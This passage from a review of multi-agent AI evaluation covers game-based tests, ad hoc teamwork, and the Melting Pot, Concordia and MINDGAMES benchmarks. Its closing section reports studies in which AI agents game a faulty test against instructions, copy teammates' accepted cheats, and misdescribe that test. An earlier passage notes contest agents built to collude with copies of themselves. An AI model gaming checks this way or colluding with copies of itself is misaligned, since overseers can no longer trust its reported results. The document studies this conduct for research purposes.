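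Rankings also change from game to game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading language models from early 2026 on chess, poker and Werewolf, a game in which two secret werewolves try to deceive the other players. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, while GPT-5.2 came first in poker and fourth in chess. Even within poker, a model could rank high without beating most of its opponents. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it finished third in total winnings because it won so much from some of them.

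### Symmetry, test error and efficiency

A game is symmetric if agents keep their results when they change slots, as long as teammates stay together. Testers then need to try an agent in only one slot. Soccer is partly symmetric, since two teams can swap sides but a striker can't swap with the goalkeeper without changing the game.

In an asymmetric game, the tester has to try the agent in every role. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each model in a pair play 20 chess games with each colour. In poker, they dealt every sequence of hands twice, swapping the seats and cards the second time, which also reduced the effect of luck.

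Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo use test error, the average squared gap from the true value, to define two more quantities:

reliability = *e*^(−test error)

efficiency = reliability ÷ time

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they don't. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a player who chooses at random has a true score of 0, and the player's average score over *K* rounds has a test error of 1/*K*.

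| Rounds | Test error | Reliability | Efficiency per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The most efficient test by this formula is a single round, although one round can only give the player 1 or −1. It makes more sense to set an acceptable error and then find the shortest test that achieves it. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo judge the five games informally, without calculating either quantity.

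### How the population narrows the range

Most of the other properties depend on the agents as well as the game, so the 2014 paper reports a range for each one. The general range runs from the lowest to the highest value possible across all evaluated agents and co-players. The paper also examines how far a bad population of co-players can lower the maximum, and how far a good one can raise the minimum, with no restriction on the evaluated agents.

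Action dependency in matching pennies, for example, has a general range of 0 to 1. If all the co-players always show heads, the evaluated agent has no differences between them to respond to, so the only possible value is 0. The minimum is 0 for any population of co-players, because the evaluated agent might always show heads.

A well-chosen population can give the prisoner's dilemma a higher reward dependency. Every agent averages a reward of at least 1/3 against always-cooperate and at most −1/3 against always-defect, so a population of those two guarantees a reward dependency of 1. Adding tit-for-tat lowers it to 2/3 for each of the three agents evaluated earlier.

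The general ranges are often too wide to help choose a game. Action dependency, reward dependency and fine discrimination can each range from 0 to 1 in all five games, though some values are estimates. The ranges for good populations are more informative, but the paper chooses the best co-players separately for each property, and there may be no single population that achieves all the resulting values.

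(The captions of the paper's charts also state the difference function the wrong way round. Taken literally, they would give a population of identical agents the highest possible dependency.)

### Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma

The table gives the general ranges that distinguish the three simplest games.

| | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grading | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/2 |
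| Partial grading | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 |
| Correlation between slots' rewards | −1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Competitive anticipation benefit | −1/2 to 1/2 | −2/3 to 2/3 | −1 to 1/2 |
| Cooperative anticipation benefit | Not defined | Not defined | −1 to 1 |

Matching pennies is purely competitive, and it rewards prediction. In a 2011 tournament for computer programs, only those that found patterns in their opponents' play did better than random. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe an intelligence test based on the game, in which the tester sorts opponents into sets by how much computing they use. An agent's score is the highest set in which it can beat every opponent.

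The main problem is that a player who shows heads or tails at random matches the other coin half the time, no matter how skilled the opponent is, so both players average 0. An agent that plays at random because it understands nothing gets the same score as one that understands its opponents well but plays at random to be safe. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say this makes the test useless for agents or opponents with a source of true randomness.

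The prisoner's dilemma is the only symmetric game of the five. It is also the only one where the correlation between the players' rewards can vary from −1 to 1, because the rules don't settle whether the players are rivals or partners. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo like this feature, but they consider the game too narrow because it has no teammates.

They also object that a simple strategy can force bad results on an intelligent opponent. For instance, no agent can average more than −1/3 against always-defect. This objection is weaker, since every evaluated agent faces the same defector and some do better against it than others.

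### The predator-prey chase

The predator-prey game is a six-step chase with three predators and one prey, of the kind Insa Cabrera later used. Predators that coordinate can do far better than those that don't, so the cooperative anticipation benefit covers its full range.

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also praise the game for grading agents well, because its partial grading never falls below 1/2, but this minimum follows from the team sizes alone. Four slots make six pairs, three with two predators and three with a predator and the prey. Two predators always get the same reward, so their pairs always produce a partial order and never a strict one. This keeps strict grading at or below 1/2 and partial grading at or above it. The team sizes also explain the correlation of 0, since the three predator pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other three have −1.

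The game's main weakness is its low ceiling. Predators that cooperate well enough always catch the prey, so the test can't distinguish good predators from excellent ones. The ceiling may not matter for simple programs, because Insa Cabrera's learning predators caught the prey in only about 54% of episodes on average, often with random teammates. A single chase is unreliable because one early move can decide it, but the tester can run many chases quickly.

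### Pac-Man and robot soccer

These two games are too complicated for Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo to calculate the ranges, so they estimate them without proofs.

In Pac-Man, one player collects pills in a maze while four ghosts chase it. The player can keep gaining points by clearing levels, so its reward has no upper limit. Using points per minute instead would change the goal of the game. The ghosts enter one at a time, so even they can't swap slots without affecting the results. As in the predator-prey game, ghosts that cooperate well make the player's efforts useless. If the player's reward is always the opposite of the ghosts', then of the ten pairs of slots, the six pairs of ghosts have a correlation of 1 and the four that pair the player with a ghost have −1. The average is 0.2, which fits the paper's description of the game as slightly more cooperative than competitive.

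For robot soccer, the paper gives a correlation of 0, but this doesn't follow from its own definition. With two teams of five, each of the ten slots has four teammates and five opponents. That makes 40 ordered pairs with a correlation of 1 and 50 with −1:

(40 − 50) ÷ 90 = −1/9

The error is small, and the correct value is of little use for judging how people or robots play. When teams are fixed and their rewards are opposite, the average depends only on the team sizes. Eleven-a-side soccer would get −1/21, although its players probably don't cooperate any more than five-a-side players do.

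Soccer's one clear advantage over the chase games is that it keeps getting harder as opponents improve. Players can also limit what others can do. For example, a robot that gets knocked over can only stand up again. But luck affects the results, so a tester needs many long matches to average it out.

### Why none of the five is valid

| Game | Bounded rewards | Symmetric | Reliable | Efficient | Reason for rejecting it |
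|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Yes | No | No | Yes | Too narrow: no cooperation |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too narrow: no teammates |
| Predator-prey | Yes | No | No | Yes | Useful only at low levels |
| Pac-Man | No | No | No | No | Useful only at low levels |
| Robot soccer | Yes | No | No | No | Too broad: also tests understanding of motion |

I think Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo are wrong to call matching pennies unreliable. Their reason is that everybody gets the same result against a random player, but this shows that the game lacks discrimination in that case. The result is still reliable in their sense, because it comes close to its true value within about 100 rounds.

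The reasons for rejecting the games also differ in seriousness. Narrowness is the easiest to fix, because the definition of social intelligence allows for many environments, so a tester can combine several narrow games. A faster prey or a larger grid might raise the ceiling of the chase. But soccer scores would still depend on how well players predict the ball, even if the tester added other games.

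### A better environment

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo leave the design of a better environment to future work, but list six features that it should have:

1. It has at least two teams, with at least two agents in each.
2. Agents affect one another's rewards.
3. Rewards are bounded and depend only on the agents' actions, which should also make the game symmetric.
4. It has no easy equilibrium, since intelligent agents would all find it and score the same.
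5. It has varied spaces to move around in, so that agents can't specialise in one layout.
6. Agents can influence which actions are available to others.

The first feature limits how well the environment can rank agents individually. With two teams of two, two of the six pairs of slots are teammates, who always tie, so strict grading can't exceed 2/3. The tester can avoid this limit by comparing agents that take turns in the same slot, with the same teammates and opponents.

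The sixth feature doesn't guarantee that the environment is social, because a robot can knock another over by accident. An environment can also be social without this feature, since a poker player can bluff without changing what anybody is allowed to do.

The fifth feature creates a bigger problem, because moving around any space takes some spatial ability. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge this and suggest using enough variety that other abilities don't bias the average. Variety would stop an agent from memorising one maze, but an agent that navigates better would still have an advantage in most mazes. The tester could measure that advantage by also having each agent move through the same spaces alone.

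## Testing agents with unfamiliar co-players

An agent that always works with the same partners may learn their habits without learning how to deal with anyone else. AI researchers therefore test agents with co-players they didn't train with. Designers of these tests have to choose the same things as in Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's formula: the environments, the co-players, the slots, the rewards, and the weight of each case. They usually state the first four but say little about the weights.

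### Swapping one member of a team

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation between agents that haven't planned or practised together, like strangers who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or first-aid training. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, proposed a way to compare two agents as ad hoc teammates:

1. Choose a domain, such as robot soccer, and a pool of possible teammates.
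2. Draw a task from the domain, such as a match against a particular opponent.
3. Draw a team from the pool that can be expected to reach a minimum score on the task.
4. Remove one member at random.
5. Run the task with the first evaluated agent in the empty place, then with the second. Add each team's score to that agent's total.
6. Repeat from step 2. The agent with the higher total is the better teammate for this domain and pool.

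The evaluated agents know the domain and the pool, but not which teammates they will get.

Suppose step 4 removes a goalkeeper. Agent G notices the empty goal and takes over as goalkeeper, and the team averages 1 point per match. Agent H chases the ball, and the team averages 0.4. Both had the same teammates and opponents, so over enough matches the 0.6-point difference must come from G and H. This method assigns credit more directly than randomly assigning people to teams, because researchers can rerun the same match with one program changed.

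But the procedure doesn't control for general ability, since G would also have an advantage if it simply ran faster. The procedure also lets the tester decide how likely each task and team is to come up, and adding raw scores gives more influence to tasks that award more points. Stone and colleagues expected researchers to start with a narrow range of tasks and teammates and widen it later.

One of their examples shows how understanding a teammate can raise a team's total reward. A teacher and a learner take turns choosing between three options with uncertain rewards, aiming to maximise their combined total. The teacher knows that the options yield 10, 8 and 5 on average. The learner can't choose the 10, and it picks whichever of the other two has the higher average so far. If it has had bad luck with the 8, it will keep choosing the 5. A teacher that ignored the learner would always choose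 the 10, but one that understands the learner can choose the 8 to show it a better result. This lowers their expected total by 2 in the current round, but raises it by 3 in every later round in which the learner switches to the 8 as a result.

Sixteen years later, researchers still lack a standard set of teammates for testing agents. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for ad hoc teamwork, notes that researchers design their own, so results from different papers aren't comparable. The library offers a shared set for three games, made up of hand-written programs, trained agents and agents based on human data. The type of teammate affects scores. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), two learning methods did moderately better with unfamiliar teammates trained by reinforcement learning than with hand-written ones. Neither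 method improved much as it gained experience with a teammate of either kind.

### Visitors and residents

A company that makes self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue that a test should vary how common the evaluated agents are.

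The Melting Pot test suite had 21 games for 2 to 16 players. Agents trained in each game with one another, then faced unfamiliar co-players in about 85 test scenarios. The researchers had trained these co-players to have particular habits, such as cleaning a polluted river only when others did. The evaluated agents were a minority of the players in visitor mode and the majority in resident mode. In universalization mode, copies of one agent filled every slot.

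The mode can matter a lot in the prisoner's dilemma from earlier sections. Suppose each of four players plays the repeated game with the other three, and any unfamiliar co-players always cooperate.

| Mode | Line-up | Always-defect scores | Tit-for-tat scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | One evaluated agent, three co-players | 1 | 1/3 |
| Resident | Three evaluated agents, one co-player | 1/9 | 1/3 |
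| Universalization | Four evaluated agents | −1/3 | 1/3 |

An agent that always defects wins as a visitor but loses in the other two modes, because it does badly when its co-players also always defect.

Melting Pot scores the evaluated agents by their average reward, excluding the rewards of their co-players. When several evaluated agents play together, the group's score does not show how much each agent contributed. This suits Leibo and colleagues' purpose of comparing methods for training whole populations of agents.

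Some agents did well with their training partners but badly with strangers. For several learning methods, the researchers also trained a "prosocial" version that tried to maximise everyone's average reward. In a game where cooperating is risky, two of these versions matched the selfish ones in training but scored closer to random in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In the river-cleaning game, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

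The training score partly controls for general ability, because an agent that does well with familiar partners can evidently play the game. But the overall ranking doesn't adjust for this score. A method called V-MPO came first on average largely because it did better in competitive games, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on how much each scenario counts. They rescaled each scenario so that the worst agent got 0 and the best got 1, then took simple averages. Adding a new agent can therefore change how much a scenario affects the comparison between two existing agents.

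Results also depend on whose reward is counted. On average, co-players earned more alongside the prosocial agents, so those agents would have looked better if the main score had included co-players' rewards. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios but kept the same main score.

### The Concordia contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, carried the visitor and resident modes over to language-model agents. (Leibo and Hernández-Orallo are among the authors.) In the Concordia contest, held in 2024, agents described what they wanted to do in ordinary language, and a "game master" program decided what happened. The contest had five kinds of situation:

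- friends choosing a pub
- merchants haggling over fruit
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- reality-show contestants playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma

There were 197 participants, and 25 teams entered a final agent. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar co-players.

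Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 9B. Teams could write only the code around it, such as code for memory, calculations and prompts, so no team could win by using a stronger model. This controls well for one part of general ability, but code that helps an agent calculate could still raise its score. The contest also compared only designs built on one small model, rather than different language models.

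The paper describes the reward in two ways. The general protocol scores an agent by the proportion of players who adopt cooperative strategies, while the contest details refer to each agent's individual returns. The organisers expected the two measures to agree because they designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone. They also included some uncooperative co-players and some irrational ones that an agent could exploit, and the measures could differ in those cases.

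The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the theoretical minimum and 1 is the maximum. Only five agents significantly outperformed a baseline called the rational agent. Scores tended to be 0.1 to 0.2 lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or coordination. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, which suggests they had tuned the agents to those scenarios.

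The top five agents and the baseline then played one another. This final resembled one generation of the Darwin-Wallace distribution, with the survivors of the first round as the new co-players.

| Agent | Elo rating in the first round | Elo rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 (1st) | 1433 (6th) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
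| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

The winner's rise from fourth place may not mean much. A 24-point lead gives an agent only a 53% chance of beating another, so the top of the first-round table was close to a tie. The fall of in2ai_megamind is harder to dismiss, because its rating implied a 65% chance of beating the baseline in the first round and 46% in the final. Even so, three voting methods applied to the same final ranked it fourth and the baseline last, so its position depended on the ranking method as well as on the co-players.

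Smith and colleagues say that the visitor and resident modes let them credit results to the evaluated agent. This works for a lone visitor, because the other players stay the same. But in resident mode, an agent can gain by recognising copies of itself. One entry, Secret AIgent, had code to recognise and cooperate with its copies, and another, Sherlock, looked for possible colluders and changed its strategy if it found any. Neither tactic was enough for a good result, as the two entries came 20th and 23rd of 26 in the first round.

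### Errors, roles and rivals

*MINDGAMES* (2026), a report by the organisers and participants of a later contest, covers 944 agents from 76 teams. A server chose each agent's co-players from the other entrants and some baseline agents. In the table, an error is an illegal or badly formatted move.

| Game | What players do | Final-stage games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (3 players) | Talk, then cooperate with or defect against each opponent | 0% |
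| Colonel Blotto (2 players) | Secretly divide troops between battlefields | 8.5% |
| Codenames (4 players) | Give a teammate one-word clues to hidden words | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia (6 players) | Find the secret mafia members, or hide among the villagers | 50.3% |

In Secret Mafia, an agent could climb the rankings because its opponents made invalid moves, even if it was bad at detecting lies. The organisers conclude that the ranking partly reflects surviving other agents' errors. They place more trust in the results from the prisoner's dilemma and Colonel Blotto.

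The prisoner's dilemma had few errors, but its reward was odd. Whoever had the highest total at the end got 1, including anyone who tied for first, and everybody else got −1. Three players who always defected would therefore all get 1, as would three who always cooperated. The rule also favours alliances. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting), two players who cooperate with each other and defect against a third earn 3 + 1 = 4 per round. The third can earn at most 2, by defecting against both, and loses. An agent could get the highest reward without creating any gain for the group.

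The contest did not control for general ability, but the most capable model didn't always win. A team called In2AI trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the games. In the division with no limit on model size, it came first across the other three games, ahead of entries that prompted GPT-5. The same model also won the division for small models, so it ranked first in both populations, although its rating was 38.0 in the open division and 34.2 in the small-model division. To make later results comparable, the organisers released a frozen set of strong entrants that made few errors, which new agents can play against.

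Scores also depended on the agent's role. One team's changes raised its agent's win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while it won 88% to 96% of its games as mafia. An average over the two roles would depend as much on how often the agent was mafia as on its skill.

Success in a hidden-role game may not require much insight into what other players want. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes models that detect when a Werewolf player's votes contradict their public claims. This skill is useful, but it is partly a matter of checking text for consistency. Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, argues that every clue in the usual two-sided game points to one hidden side, so a model that is good with language can do well without simulating its opponents' incentives. Mittal adds a Jester, a role that in many versions wins by getting voted out. Suspicious behaviour then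 has two possible explanations, and a player has to consider what the suspect would gain from it.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports that a program trained only on isolated negotiations made far fewer matches once rivals competed for the same scarce customers. A version trained against rivals avoided this drop, but did badly because some of its inputs had different values in the test tournament than in training. A tester who saw only the scores might have blamed its bargaining instead of its inputs. The researchers also ran the tournament with nine language-model negotiators.

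### Crediting teamwork and not ability

Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, made the most direct attempt to separate teamwork from general ability. They gave 18 models 240 tasks, each in three versions:

1. The model works alone with all the facts.
2. It works in a team where nothing goes wrong.
3. It works in a team where one teammate causes a problem, for example by withholding a fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut.

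Only tasks that a model solves alone count towards its score. The difficult teammate follows a script that branches based on the model's replies, and the remaining members are always the same three models. Because every tested model has the same teammates, a difference in scores can be attributed to the model being tested.

| Model | Score with a difficult teammate | Score with a normal team | Drop |
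|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 96.8 | 20.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 97.9 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 | 95.9 | 24.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.9 | 88.1 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.4 | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.1 | 64.6 | 45.5 |

Models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points, which is more than the margin of error would explain for a single pair. Wu and colleagues conclude that being a good teammate is a distinct ability. Their filter is a real improvement on an unadjusted team score, but solving a task alone doesn't show that a model can also cope with a long conversation. The normal team is a closer control, and it changes the picture at the bottom of the table. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 20 points more than gpt-oss-120b, yet the difficult teammate cost them about the same. (The drop has its own flaw, since a model that starts at 64.6 has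 less to lose.)

The filter also gives models different sets of tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 238 alone and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 186. Wu and colleagues estimated what the scores would have been on a common set and found little change. Models also scored about the same on 80 held-out tasks, although the order at the top shifted within the margin of error. The live partners were the same on those tasks, so this doesn't show that the ranking would hold with different partners.

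The reward is less straightforward in the negotiation tasks, where a model gets full marks only for the deal with the highest combined value. Leading models found that deal every time when alone, in 84% of runs with a normal teammate, and in 14% with one who made threats. The deals they made under threat were still worth 95% of the best combined value on average. Giving in scores 0 even when the resulting deal is only slightly worse than the best one. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted a split worth 37 points when the best was worth 39.

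Teamwork may depend on general ability even if the two are distinct. *TeamBench* reports that across 13 models, the gains from teamwork depended strongly on how capable the model was alone, and that teams rarely beat single agents on average.

The designs with a fixed scoring procedure fill in Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's formula very differently:

| Design | Environments | Co-players | Weights | Evaluated agent's slots | Reward |
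|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone and colleagues | Tasks from a chosen domain | A pool of competent agents | Left to the tester | The removed member's | The team's score |
| Melting Pot | 21 games at first | Agents trained to have set habits | Simple averages | One, several or all | Evaluated agents' average |
| Concordia | Five kinds of situation | Organisers' characters, then finalists | Depend on the rating method | A minority or majority | Individual returns, meant to reflect cooperation |
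| *MINDGAMES* | Four games | Other entrants | Depend on who meets whom | Any role | Winning or losing |
| Wu and colleagues | 240 tasks | One scripted agent and up to three models | Eight kinds of teamwork count equally | One | Passing a check, with half marks in some negotiations |

### Conduct alone and in company

These controls are needed because an agent can behave very differently among others than when it is alone, as Vaid (2026) shows in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a dishonest one could make the program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

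When agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the difference came from the team instructions, which also stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without any teammate's example. Another experiment provides a fairer comparison by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record.

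| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still large, but it may not be entirely social, because the record gives an agent working code as well as a sign of what the team tolerates. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance also reduced copying, from 96% to 68%.

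Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It and gpt-5.6-luna would have looked fairly similar in a test of agents working alone. But Claude Opus 5.5 did not behave as well in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where it passed only 64% of the tasks in which it took over from a model that had cheated or written a false record. In one task, it called a faulty test a typo but kept the line of code that cheated on it. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

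Vaid measured conduct, not social intelligence. The agents that cheated did better than the honest ones if the reward is acceptance by the automatic check, but worse if it includes following the rules. All of Vaid's experiments used programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The results still show why a tester should include co-players that break the rules. With only honest teammates, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 4% of the time, and would have seemed at least as trustworthy in company as alone.
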